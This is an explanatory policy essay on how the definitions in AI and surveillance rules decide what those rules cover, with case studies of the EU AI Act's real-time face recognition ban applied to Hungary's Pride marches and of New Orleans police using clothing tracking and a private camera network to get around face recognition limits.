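# How definitions of prohibited categories decide what AI safety rules cover

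## How a definition sets the reach of a rule

AI safety rules are the laws, regulations and company policies that limit how people may build, sell, use or export artificial intelligence. Some forbid a practice. Others attach duties to it, such as testing before release, notifying a regulator, or getting a licence to ship a chip abroad. In each case the drafters have to define what the rule covers, such as a "high-risk" system, a "catastrophic" risk, or a model trained with more than a stated amount of computation. The bans and duties get most of the public attention, but they apply only to what fits the definition. If the definition is too narrow, even a ban with large fines can miss most of the conduct that worried its drafters. Thousands of firms whose work raised no concern can be burdened by a mild duty if its definition is too loose.

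"Definition" here includes the conditions and exceptions in a statute's later articles, which narrow a category just as much as the glossary at the front.

### The parts of a definition

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of crime prediction. Under the current text, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), nobody may sell or use an AI system that relies "solely" on profiling or personality traits to assess a person's risk of committing an offence. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts.

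The object of this rule is a system for assessing people's risk of offending. "Solely" is a qualifier, and because of it a police force that adds arrest records to a personality profile can at least argue that the ban no longer covers its tool. In other rules the qualifier concerns time ("real-time" identification) or purpose (use for law enforcement). The carve-out for human assessment is an exception. The crime-prediction ban has no threshold, meaning a level that conduct must reach before the rule applies. The Act's ban on manipulative AI has a threshold in words, "significant harm", while US chip controls use numbers. A number is easier to check than "significant harm", but it is also easier to stay just under.

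The object alone rarely narrows a rule's reach much. The Act's definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That includes both spam filters and frontier chatbots, so which systems a rule covers depends almost entirely on its qualifiers, thresholds and exceptions.

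A rule's reach also depends on who decides whether a system fits the definition. The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. Much of the Act depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. What the provider writes therefore partly determines its own legal position. The provider often also makes the first decision about whether its product falls in a category. Regulators rely on this self-classification because they could not examine every product beforehand.

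### Cumulative conditions

The ban on manipulative AI has about five cumulative conditions, meaning that all of them must hold before the ban applies. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect. It must do so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. The person must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A shopping app that tricks customers into a few small unwanted purchases might meet the first four conditions but fall outside the ban because the harm is not significant.

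An invented example gives a sense of the arithmetic. Suppose a legislature worries about AI systems that talk people into debts they cannot repay, and requires a licence for any system that (1) recommends loans, (2) to consumers, (3) during a live conversation, (4) without human review, (5) in return for a commission. Suppose also that 80% of the worrying systems meet each condition, and that meeting one has no bearing on meeting another. The share that the rule reaches is then

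0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. Each condition looks generous by itself, yet two thirds of the problem lies outside the rule. To reach 90% of the worrying systems with five independent conditions, each condition would have to fit about 98% of them.

The 33% figure assumes that the five conditions are independent. The rule would reach 80% of systems if the same 80% met every condition, and none if each condition excluded a different fifth. The calculation also assumes that systems are fixed, but a lender who wants to avoid the licence can choose which condition to fail and will presumably choose the cheapest. For rules whose targets are well advised, 33% may therefore be too high.

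Exceptions also narrow a rule when any one of them is enough to exempt a system, since each adds another way to fall outside the rule. The EU's high-risk category has several exceptions of this kind. Alternative triggers widen a rule. If a system needs a licence when it meets either of two independent tests, and each test catches 80% of the worrying cases, together they catch 96%.

### Under-inclusion, over-inclusion and the choice of precision

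A definition is under-inclusive if it misses cases the rule was meant to reach, and over-inclusive if it catches cases the rule was not meant to reach. Most definitions are both. The legal philosopher Schauer gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). The rule is meant to limit driving to responsible people, but it excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and allows some irresponsible forty-year-olds. Similarly, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog but, on its wording, admits a bear.

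Officials sometimes look past a rule's wording and decide by the reason behind it, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making. The rule is then only a rule of thumb. It becomes a rule in the full sense when officials follow its terms even where they produce the wrong result, judged by that reason. Wording matters so much in the law because, to the extent that courts and regulators treat a definition as binding, they follow it even in cases it wrongly includes or leaves out.

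A rule that covers too much is easier to correct than one that covers too little. Letting the guide dog in seems a smaller assertion of authority than extending the sign to bears and pigs, though Schauer cautions that this depends on how one weighs official overreach against official inaction. Similarly, an AI regulator can decline to pursue a harmless system that the wording covers, but it has far less freedom to punish a harmful one that the wording leaves out, because a court may presume that the legislature excluded whatever it did not include.

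Drafters can avoid some of this by writing less precisely. Schauer contrasts a police officer who may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles an hour with one instructed to "ensure safe driving". Lawyers call the first kind of command a rule and the second a standard. The economic analysis in Kaplow (1992), *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when the law is given its content. The legislature settles a rule's content in advance, which makes the rule costlier to draft. Much of a standard's content is left until someone has to decide how to act, or until an adjudicator judges what they did, which makes the standard costlier for both to apply. The drafting cost is mostly incurred once, while the cost of interpretation recurs, so precision is most worthwhile where many people repeatedly face the same question.

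Kaplow also distinguishes how precisely a law is specified in advance from how detailed it is. A rule can be simple or detailed, and so can a court's application of a standard. Some complaints that rules are under-inclusive are really about a particular rule being too simple, and a more detailed rule would address them. But more detail does not help with cases nobody foresaw. Schauer calls this problem open texture. Even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly today may fit badly in circumstances its drafters could not have imagined. New AI capabilities arrive within months, so the problem is hard to dismiss as merely theoretical.

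### The case for narrow wording

Narrow definitions have good reasons behind them. People should be able to find out beforehand what will incur a penalty, and a company needs to know whether a product is prohibited before it spends money building it. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out how it applies to them, so precise wording serves the rule's purpose. Precision also restrains officials, because an officer enforcing a 55-mile-per-hour limit cannot decide what speed is unlawful.

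The same AI system can serve harmful and harmless ends, which is another reason to define categories narrowly. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, relied on this reasoning when it narrowed the term "safety component". In the legislators' view, the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked pushing systems into the high-risk category without justification. The regulation also added two bans on sexual imagery, which its preamble defends as "closely tailored" interferences with free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. A broader ban would have been harder to defend that way.

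A narrow definition protects less when the regulated party can easily change the feature that the definition depends on. A provider can rewrite its marketing copy in an afternoon, but retraining a large model or redesigning a chip takes months and a great deal of money. A definition based on a model's training or a chip's design can therefore be quite precise before avoidance becomes routine.

### Breach, design-around and dispute

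Under the invented loan licence, a firm that meets all five conditions and operates without a licence commits a breach. A second firm emails its recommendations ten minutes after the live conversation instead of giving them during it. Its customers end up with the same loans, but the system no longer meets the third condition. This is a design-around, a change that takes a product outside the definition while it serves much the same use. A third firm has one employee approve recommendations in batches of five hundred and calls this "human review". The regulator disagrees, and the two have a dispute about coverage until someone with authority settles what the phrase means. If a fourth firm introduces careful human review and stops the bad loans, it has also left the category, but the rule has achieved its purpose.

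In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, the socio-legal scholar McBarnet (2001) studied how firms designed around tax and accounting rules, which she called "creative compliance". Firms looked for gaps in the law, exemptions they could restructure themselves to fit, and rigid definitions and thresholds. Her best-known example is the "orphan subsidiary". British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' losses and debts in its group accounts. The Companies Act 1985 defined company B as a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board.

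So firms set up companies with two classes of shares in equal numbers. Company A held the ordinary shares in the new company, B, and A's bank held the preference shares, so A had no more than 50% of the equity. A and the bank each appointed half of B's directors, so A did not control the composition of the board either. But A's directors had two votes each for every one held by the bank's directors, so A won every vote. B could then borrow heavily without the debt appearing in A's accounts. Meeting either statutory test would have brought B within the definition, which should have made the definition harder to escape, but this arrangement avoided both tests.

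Parliament replaced the definition in 1989 with a broader one based on whether one company actually dominated the other. McBarnet describes this as part of a wider move towards principles and judging transactions by their substance rather than their legal form, because each new specific rule tends to prompt a new device for avoiding it. But broad principles, as the previous section explained, give less notice and leave more to the official who applies them. Some drafters mix the two approaches. The AI Act's definition of "real-time" identification, for instance, includes limited short delays "in order to avoid circumvention".

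Design-arounds and disputes also overlap. As McBarnet points out, a firm's claim to be outside the law is only a claim until a court rules on it. Many such claims succeed because nobody contests them. Under the AI Act, a provider's motive is relevant. According to *Article 80* of the Act, published online by the European Commission, an authority that finds a system wrongly classified as not high-risk orders the provider to make it comply, and the provider is fined if it fails to do so in time. If the provider misclassified the system to circumvent the requirements, the misclassification is itself grounds for a fine.

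### Who writes, applies and overrules the definitions

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wrote the definitions in the EU's AI Act. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it from 27 July 2026. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses, such as employment, and by 12 months for regulated products. The two new bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

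Some EU definitions are easier to change than others. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add or change uses on the Act's high-risk list, Annex III, through delegated acts, within limits the Act sets. Only new legislation can change the list of prohibited practices in Article 5. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of both lists, sets two conditions for reopening the prohibitions, both of which must be met: an emerging practice undermines EU values or rights and is not covered by the present list, and other EU law does not cover it either. When the Commission consulted member states in 2025, most of those present saw no need to change the list. Parliament and the Council nevertheless added the two bans in July 2026.

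Providers usually apply the EU definitions first. A provider that considers an Annex III system not to be high-risk must document its reasoning and register the system, and a national market surveillance authority can overrule it. The Commission decides how to classify the most capable general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider whose model meets the criteria for "systemic risk" must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that the model should not be classified that way, but the Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate models on its own initiative. The Commission also publishes guidance on the prohibitions, which its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes as non-binding. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the definitions are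 interpreted.

AI companies write their own frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that name dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. Each company chooses its capability thresholds and can rewrite them. It also tests its own models and decides whether one has crossed a threshold. State law has begun to change this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from those that do not. New York has passed a related law, the RAISE Act. California's law defines which developers it covers and what counts as a catastrophic risk, but it leaves the finer capability thresholds to the companies.

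The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, sets US export controls on chips. It writes the technical definitions into its regulations and can revise them much faster than a legislature could, often without inviting comment first. Exporters first classify their own products against the Bureau's control list, and can ask it for an official classification if they are unsure. The Bureau can disagree with an exporter's classification. It can also write to a single company and require a licence for a product below every published threshold. Courts have only a small role in reviewing these decisions, so exporters have few ways to challenge the Bureau's reading of a definition.

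## Real-time face recognition and Budapest Pride

The AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places since 2 February 2025, with a few exceptions. Six weeks later, Hungary's parliament made attending a banned Pride march an offence and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. In *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*, the Euronews journalist Zsiros quoted Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, as calling Hungary the Act's "first big test".

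### Five conditions

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification systems in places open to the public for law enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into five conditions, all of which must be met for it to apply. For each condition, the table gives one case that meets it and one that does not.

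| Condition | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | Ceiling cameras in a metro station that match passengers against a database | An e-gate that compares a traveller with their own passport photo |
| Use | A police force running the system | A company selling it |
| Real-time | Screening everyone who enters a concert | Searching the footage after the concert |
| Publicly accessible space | A shop, a stadium, a ticketed concert | A website, a prison, a workplace with badge entry |
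| Law enforcement | A transport company providing security under police instructions | A bank looking for fraud on its own behalf |

Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data (here, their faces) with a reference database. In the Commission's view, people are actively involved only if they consciously step in front of a camera, as they do at a metro barrier that scans faces instead of tickets; telling them about the cameras is not enough. A police body camera counts as remote if it films a demonstration of several hundred people without targeting anyone in particular.

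This ban covers only the use of a system, while the Act's other prohibitions generally cover its sale too. A company may therefore sell a police force a live face recognition system that the force is not allowed to use in the street. The rules for high-risk systems govern the sale.

A publicly accessible space is a physical place open to "an undetermined number of natural persons", whoever owns it and whether or not they need a ticket. An airport's common areas are publicly accessible, but its passport control is not.

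Law enforcement covers preventing, investigating, detecting and prosecuting criminal offences, carrying out criminal penalties, and protecting against threats to public security. Private bodies fall within it only when they act on behalf of the authorities. A supermarket that runs live face recognition against shoplifters on its own initiative is probably outside the ban, for the same reason as the bank, although EU data protection law still applies to it. The Commission's guidelines give police use of the technology to identify a shoplifter as an example of prohibited use.

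### Exceptions that need a national law

Police may use real-time identification only when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing persons or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to look for a suspect in any of sixteen categories of serious crime, such as murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

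The guidelines apply this to a city festival. Police break the ban if they scan everyone at the entrances against a watchlist in the hope of catching some wanted people, even if the list includes drug traffickers. The exception may cover a live search for one wanted trafficker if the police have his photograph and reason to believe he will be there.

Each exception applies only in member states that have passed a law allowing it. Without such a law, the police may not run a live search even for a kidnapped child. Where there is one, a judge or independent authority must authorise each use, and the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and limit the search in time, area and target. Police who want to identify people in a crowd will therefore usually find it easier to wait until the search no longer counts as real-time than to use an exception.

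### What counts as "real-time"

Article 3(42) defines a real-time system as one that captures biometric data, compares it and identifies the person, all "without a significant delay". The definition includes "limited short delays", so police presumably cannot avoid the ban by holding each image for thirty seconds before searching.

The Act doesn't specify how many minutes make a delay significant, and the Commission leaves the question to case-by-case assessment. As a rule of thumb, though, paragraph 310 of its guidelines treats a delay as significant "at least" once the person has probably left the place where a camera captured their face. So a ten-minute delay could be significant at a metro barrier, where passengers are gone in seconds, but not in a stadium. The test is harder to apply to a march, because it is unclear whether "the place" is the street corner or the whole route. Someone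 may stay in the procession for four hours but pass any one camera in under a minute.

The words "at least" leave more room for argument. A delay is significant once the person has probably left, but a search before then is not necessarily real-time.

The Commission's main example is a concert. If a system checks visitors' faces as they come in, the identification is real-time, and the ban applies when police do it. If the system only films the visitors, and police later run identification software on the recording to find the offender in an incident during the concert, the identification is "post", or delayed, and the ban does not cover it. The cameras, faces and software can be identical in both cases, and the Commission acknowledges that the same devices increasingly do both jobs, so the distinction depends on when the identification happens.

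A search during the interval, with the audience still inside, falls somewhere between the two. Under the rule of thumb, it is hard to call the delay significant. But the police could easily get around the definition by searching after the audience had gone home, unless they needed to catch someone on the spot.

A search on a still photograph can also be real-time. Paragraph 312 gives the example of a police officer who covertly photographs someone with a mobile phone and submits the picture for an immediate database search. The Commission thinks the ban may cover this "depending on the circumstances", but does not say which circumstances matter.

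The Act's preamble treats live identification as especially dangerous because it can intrude on the private life of much of the population, make people feel constantly watched, and discourage them from demonstrating. It also leaves little opportunity to check or correct a match before officers act on it. Only this concern about errors depends on speed. Someone deciding whether to join a demonstration has much the same reason to stay at home if the police will identify them days later, so the definition is too narrow for the aim of protecting demonstrations.

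### Searches after the event

The AI Act allows delayed identification but treats it as high-risk. Under Article 26(10), as adopted in 2024, police searching for a particular suspect need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the first identification of a possible suspect based on objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence. The article forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person. It also bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. The offence does not have to be serious, whereas it does for a live search for a suspect.

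These safeguards are among the high-risk duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed, and they will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Until then, a police force whose search counts as delayed avoids both the ban and the safeguards that the Act provides in its place.

Other law still restricts such searches. *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, a legal analysis by Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues for four civil-society organisations, cites the EU directive on police data, which lets police process biometric data only where strictly necessary. It also cites *Glukhin v. Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found that using face recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester violated the right to privacy. But these are general tests, and someone usually has to go to court to enforce them.

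Police have a good case for searching footage after a specific crime. They often learn of an assault or a burglary only once it is over, and a recording may be their only lead. They can confine the search to one face, whereas a live system scans everyone who passes the camera. Detectives also have time to compare a match with witness statements or phone records before they arrest anyone, which partly addresses the worry about errors. If the ban also covered delayed searches and kept its present exceptions, police could not use face recognition to solve many ordinary crimes, since burglary and common assault are not among the sixteen categories.

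This argument depends on the police looking for a few people in a crowd. It is much weaker when the offence is attendance, because then everyone in the footage is a suspect.

### The Hungarian law

Hungarian police have been able to use face recognition in criminal investigations since 2015. *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), which the Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee sent to a UN human rights expert, describes how this power expanded. In 2024 it was extended to petty offences that carry a prison sentence, but these did not include the offences protesters usually commit. On 18 March 2025 parliament extended it to all petty offences, in a package of amendments passed within a day. The amendments took effect on 15 April.

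The same package required the police to ban assemblies that violate Hungary's Child Protection Act, which since 2021 had restricted minors' access to content that "depicts or propagates" homosexuality or gender change. Attending a banned assembly became a petty offence, with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500) that the state could collect as a tax. Organisers risked up to a year in prison. Marchers who covered their faces to avoid the cameras risked the same maximum sentence.

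According to the three Hungarian groups, no law or court had defined "depicts" or "propagates". In May 2025 the police accepted a small march for LGBTQI rights, and less than two weeks later they banned a larger event with the same agenda. Rulings by the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, suggested that police could ban an event just for having a speaker known to be LGBTQI. Since police could now use face recognition for any petty offence, this loose definition of a forbidden assembly also determined whose faces they could search for.

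The searches use still images. Police take a face from their own video of a demonstration, CCTV or another source, and send it to a face recognition system at the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. (The three groups say the Ministry of Energy operates the system.) Software turns the face into a biometric template and compares it with a register built from identity cards, passports, driving licences and other official records. It returns codes for the five closest matches, and an officer decides which may be the suspect.

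### Was it real-time?

Simon and colleagues argue that the law allows real-time identification. Police can open a petty offence procedure on the spot during a demonstration and, on their reading of the legislation, connect directly to the institute's system. An officer could submit a frame from new footage and receive five candidates within moments, while the marcher was still in the street. This is close to the Commission's example of the officer with the phone, so Hungary's use of still images does not by itself show that the identification isn't real-time.

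The authors go further than the guidelines by treating a search as real-time unless the person has probably left the scene. As noted above, the guidelines' phrase "at least" does not quite support this. The Hungarian procedure also takes time, because police must open a case before they search, the system analyses images individually, and an officer has to choose between the candidates. Processing a crowd of 100,000 might take days. The law also lets police search stored footage, which would normally be delayed identification. It therefore permits both real-time and delayed searches, and whether a particular search broke the ban depends on what the police did.

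The authorities have disclosed very little about how police use face recognition. Simon and colleagues inferred police practice from the legislation and filed a freedom of information request to confirm it. Between March and July 2025, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union sent such requests to all the major authorities involved. Several provided nothing or denied responsibility for the data. The union could not find out the software's make, accuracy, capacity or processing speed, on which the definition of "real-time" depends.

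Article 5(1)(h) bans the "use" of real-time identification, but Simon and colleagues object to a law that authorises it. A statute does not obviously breach the ban before anyone has applied it. The Commission could have challenged the statute on another ground, because national laws that authorise real-time identification must stay within the Act's limits.

### Was it law enforcement?

Hungarian law separates petty offences, also translated as "infractions", from crimes. If attending a banned march is not a "criminal offence", identifying the marchers may not count as law enforcement under the Act, in which case the Act's ban on live face recognition would not apply, however quick the search was. That would be odd, because police would be freer to use live face recognition against jaywalkers than against burglars.

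Simon and colleagues reply that a national label does not decide whether an offence is criminal under EU law. They rely on case C-439/19, about penalty points for Latvian drivers, in which the EU's Court of Justice considered an offence's classification in national law, its nature and the severity of the penalty. The fines for marchers are meant to punish. Hungary's data protection law also places petty offence procedures under the EU directive on police data, which covers criminal matters. The Commission's guidelines support this argument because they treat the purposes in the AI Act's definition of law enforcement as the same as the directive's.

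The civil-society groups' argument seems considerably stronger on this question than on timing. If it is right, none of the exceptions would help Hungary, because an offence punishable only by a fine falls far short of the four-year threshold.

The Commission did not take up this second question when Zsiros asked about the plan in March 2025. A spokesperson said that legality would depend on whether the police used the software in real time or after the event. Benifei gave a broader answer, saying that the Act forbids using biometric cameras to identify peaceful protesters unless they are linked to serious crimes. Article 5(1)(h) does not cover delayed searches, though many supporters of the ban may have thought they had achieved the broader protection he described. Zsiros also asked the Hungarian government for comment and reported no reply. The official reasoning for the amendments, that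 assemblies must respect children's right to proper physical, mental and moral development, does not address either question about the AI Act.

### The marches and the change of government

Budapest Pride took place on 28 June 2025 despite a police ban. Brussels Signal's *Hungary new governement backs Budapest pride* puts the crowd at between 100,000 and 200,000, with some Hungarian estimates higher. The organisers held the march jointly with the city of Budapest and argued that a municipal event fell outside the definition of an assembly, so it did not need police approval. The national authorities disagreed, and police opened an investigation into the mayor.

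But the authorities also announced that they would not start petty offence procedures against participants. Police may request a face search only after opening a procedure, so they probably did not use face recognition to fine people for marching. There seems to be no published evidence on whether they ran it on the crowd for any other reason.

Pécs Pride, in southern Hungary, had no such municipal protection on 4 October 2025. The police banned it, the Kúria upheld the ban, and people marched anyway. It was the first event to fall fully within the new laws, according to *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025) by ECNL, a civil-society legal centre. The police questioned the organiser as a criminal suspect. Prosecutors charged the organisers of both marches in February 2026 and dropped the charges on 4 June, according to Wahl's *Hungary* (2026).

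Before the Budapest march, nearly fifty rights groups urged the Commission to act. Before the Pécs march, ECNL and two other groups asked it to open infringement proceedings under the AI Act, and in mid-October ECNL was still criticising the Commission's silence. Wahl's chronology of rule-of-law developments in Hungary, which runs from January to mid-August 2026, lists no such proceedings. The Commission did win an older case against the 2021 child protection rules on which the march bans rested. On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice held that those rules broke EU law and, for the first time, found a country in breach of the Union's founding values, but it did not address the meaning of "real-time".

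Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán's government on 12 April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority. The new interior minister said that Pride "must be made possible", but he did not consider changing the assembly law an immediate priority. Vatai's *„Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre* (2026) pointed out that the police accepted the June 2026 march under the same provisions they had used to ban the previous one, so whether a march was lawful depended on how the police chose to read the law that year. hvg.hu's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől* (2026) reported that six organisations wanted parliament to repeal the provisions. They also wanted the earlier face recognition law restored, followed by a public consultation on how serious an offence should be before police may use the technology.

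*Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the “Homo-Propaganda” Law* (Ellerton, 2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 parliament removed the prohibitions on "promotion" and "depiction" of homosexuality and transgender identity from the Child Protection Act, by 139 votes to 51. The assembly law takes its definition of a forbidden march from that Act, so the power to ban Pride has presumably lost most of its basis. The status of face recognition is less clear. Its 2025 extension to all petty offences is in separate legislation, and unless parliament has repealed that too, Hungarian police can still run a face search on someone for jaywalking.

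## What counts as biometric data

Laws on police surveillance often cover only software that analyses faces or other "biometric data", which roughly means measurements of a person's body or behaviour. But software can also follow someone across a city by their red coat and rucksack, and many of these laws do not cover that.

### Following people by their clothes

The American company Veritone sells a video-search tool called Track. An investigator specifies body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing or accessories, and the software looks for people who match. It can then assemble a timeline of one person's movements across cameras. Police can feed it footage from body cameras, drones, YouTube and residents' doorbells. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025), Track had 400 customers, including state and local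 police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors had been using it since August 2024.

Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said the vision behind Track was "if we're not allowed to track people's faces, how do we assist" in identifying criminals or malicious behaviour. By that account, Track is a way around limits on face recognition, but Steelberg also said it works when a face is hidden or out of view, which is useful to police whether or not the law restricts face recognition. Another Veritone executive called it a "culling tool" for getting through long recordings faster. Steelberg would not name the cases in which police had used Track as evidence, so it is unclear whether any force uses it in a place that bans face recognition.

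The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which learned of Track from the magazine's reporters, said Track was the first non-biometric tracking system it had seen used at scale in the United States. ACLU lawyer Nathan Wessler gave the example of someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter. He said following that person through many saved video feeds is "pretty equivalent to face recognition". He also argued that police could now search footage they would previously have ignored because it showed no clear faces.

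The equivalence is only partial. Track does not produce a name, and it presumably loses people who change their coat, at least if it has little else to track them by. But police who can follow someone to their front door may not need software to identify that person.

### One word in the definition

San Francisco and Oakland ban nearly all police use of face recognition, while Maine and Montana forbid it on live video and restrict other uses. New Orleans has had both a narrow and a broad definition, so comparing them shows how each applies to a product like Track.

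The New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022), a police manual chapter that took effect after the city relaxed its rules in 2022, contains the narrow definition. It defines facial recognition as an automated or semi-automated process that displays the closest matches for an image uploaded to a database and helps to identify an individual "based on the physical characteristics of an individual's face". Track is an automated process that displays matches and helps police, at least indirectly, to work out who someone is. But a search for a heavily built man in a green jacket does not use his face, so it falls outside the definition. Hair is a harder case because the manual lists "hair/hairline" among the facial features that examiners compare, but calling a search for long brown hair face recognition would still be a stretch.

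Other laws refer to "biometric data" instead of faces, a term Wessler considers far from clearly defined. People generally use it for features that do not change, such as faces, gait and fingerprints, but not clothes. Body size is somewhere in between.

New Orleans had covered tools of this kind in 2020, when its council banned face recognition and "characteristic tracking" together. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* quotes the definition of characteristic tracking, which covered any system capable of tracking people or objects by characteristics such as size, shape, clothing and accessories, or by "any other trait that can be used for tracking purposes". This describes Track almost exactly. The drafters had an existing example to work from, since the city had for years used BriefCam, a program that searches thousands of hours of video for people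 and vehicles matching a description, and the ordinance mentions it by name.

A drawback of the broad definition is that it includes objects as well as people, and speed and path as well as appearance. Read literally, it covers a traffic camera that measures how fast cars cross a junction.

In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to roll back parts of the ban, as Police Magazine (2022) reported. It is not clear whether the prohibition on characteristic tracking survived. In 2025 two council members proposed authorising the police to use "characteristic tracking", according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*. The proposal failed, but it suggests that officers did not clearly have permission already. An undated draft of a new manual chapter, the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*,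 would let officers use such systems with a lieutenant's written approval. It describes them as not relying on "personally identifiable features", which is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of a person's age, weight and shape in the draft's own definition.

No American state or city seems to have amended its face recognition law to cover Track since the magazine's report. There is a case for leaving these laws unchanged. Lawmakers passed many of them after wrongful arrests in which officers had trusted a face match too much, and after studies had found the software less accurate on nonwhite faces. A false face match gives police the name of an innocent person who may have been nowhere near the crime, while a search for a green jacket gives them video clips that an officer can watch and compare with the witness's description. Singling out faces therefore makes sense if the aim is to prevent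 mistaken identity, but the definition is too narrow if the aim is to stop police from following people around a city.

### Who "uses" a private camera network

Some definitions depend on what the police do with the technology. In New Orleans the disputed word was "use".

The city had argued about similar words before. In November 2020 it told the ACLU that its police department "does not employ facial recognition software", although detectives had been asking the state to run searches for them. The ordinance passed soon afterwards was much harder to read as allowing such requests. It said city officials could not "obtain, retain, possess, access, sell, or use" the banned technology, or any information derived from it. They could still use evidence from face recognition, such as an unprompted tip, but only if the city had not produced it, asked for it or known about it.

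The 2022 amendment let police request face recognition searches in investigations of violent crime. They had to send a still image to a state centre, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match, and they could not use the technology as a "surveillance tool". Investigators complained that the process was slow and often produced nothing. City records showed one arrest from these searches between October 2022 and spring 2025.

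Meanwhile, many officers were getting matches from Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde. It has about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars and other private property in New Orleans, of which about 200 can recognise faces. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that, from early 2023, the network compared passers-by with a watch list and sent the names and locations of possible matches to an app on officers' phones. Project NOLA claimed to have helped with at least 34 arrests. At least four people arrested with its help faced only nonviolent charges, and the police included none of the cases in their mandatory reports to the council. Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick stopped the automated alerts in April 2025, after the newspaper began requesting records about them.

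Some officials argued that the police had not broken the ordinance, because they did not own the cameras or have a contract with Lagarde and were only receiving tips. The district attorney, Jason Williams, compared Lagarde to a "Miss Johnson" who looks out of her window and reports a crime.

The comparison is reasonable for a call that nobody asked for, but much weaker for an officer who has installed an app to receive the alerts, and weaker still when a detective asks for help. In 2024, a detective sent Lagarde still images of a man who had snatched a phone. Lagarde used a clothing-recognition tool to find earlier footage with a better view of the man's face, and face recognition then suggested a name. After the detective obtained a warrant, Lagarde added the man to the watch list, and a few days later the cameras detected him and alerted the police. A police sergeant said that the detective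 had asked only for videos of the suspect, not his location. Whatever the detective intended, the clothing search supplied the picture that made the face search possible, so a law that covers only the face search leaves out part of the process.

The 2025 proposal would have settled the matter by letting the police or a third-party operator scan public places live. Its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025), and Project NOLA kept sending face matches to state police and federal agencies. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reported in December that Lagarde was also still sending city police tips he called "unsolicited" about people he knew the police were looking for. Ryan Calo, a law professor, called the arrangement a "shell game" with the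 legal duties that apply to police.

*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) cites emails showing that city officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects in November 2025. The privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber, who obtained the emails, filed a complaint against officers who had done this. He says the department dismissed it on the grounds that a request was not a "use" of face recognition.

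That argument would have failed under the 2020 wording, which covered information derived from the technology and whose exception did not cover searches made at the city's request. The department's 2022 manual also bans "use" of face recognition as a surveillance tool, but it separately requires officers to send all face recognition requests through the department's intelligence unit. Even if asking for a search does not count as "use", an officer who emailed Lagarde directly would seem to have broken that second rule.

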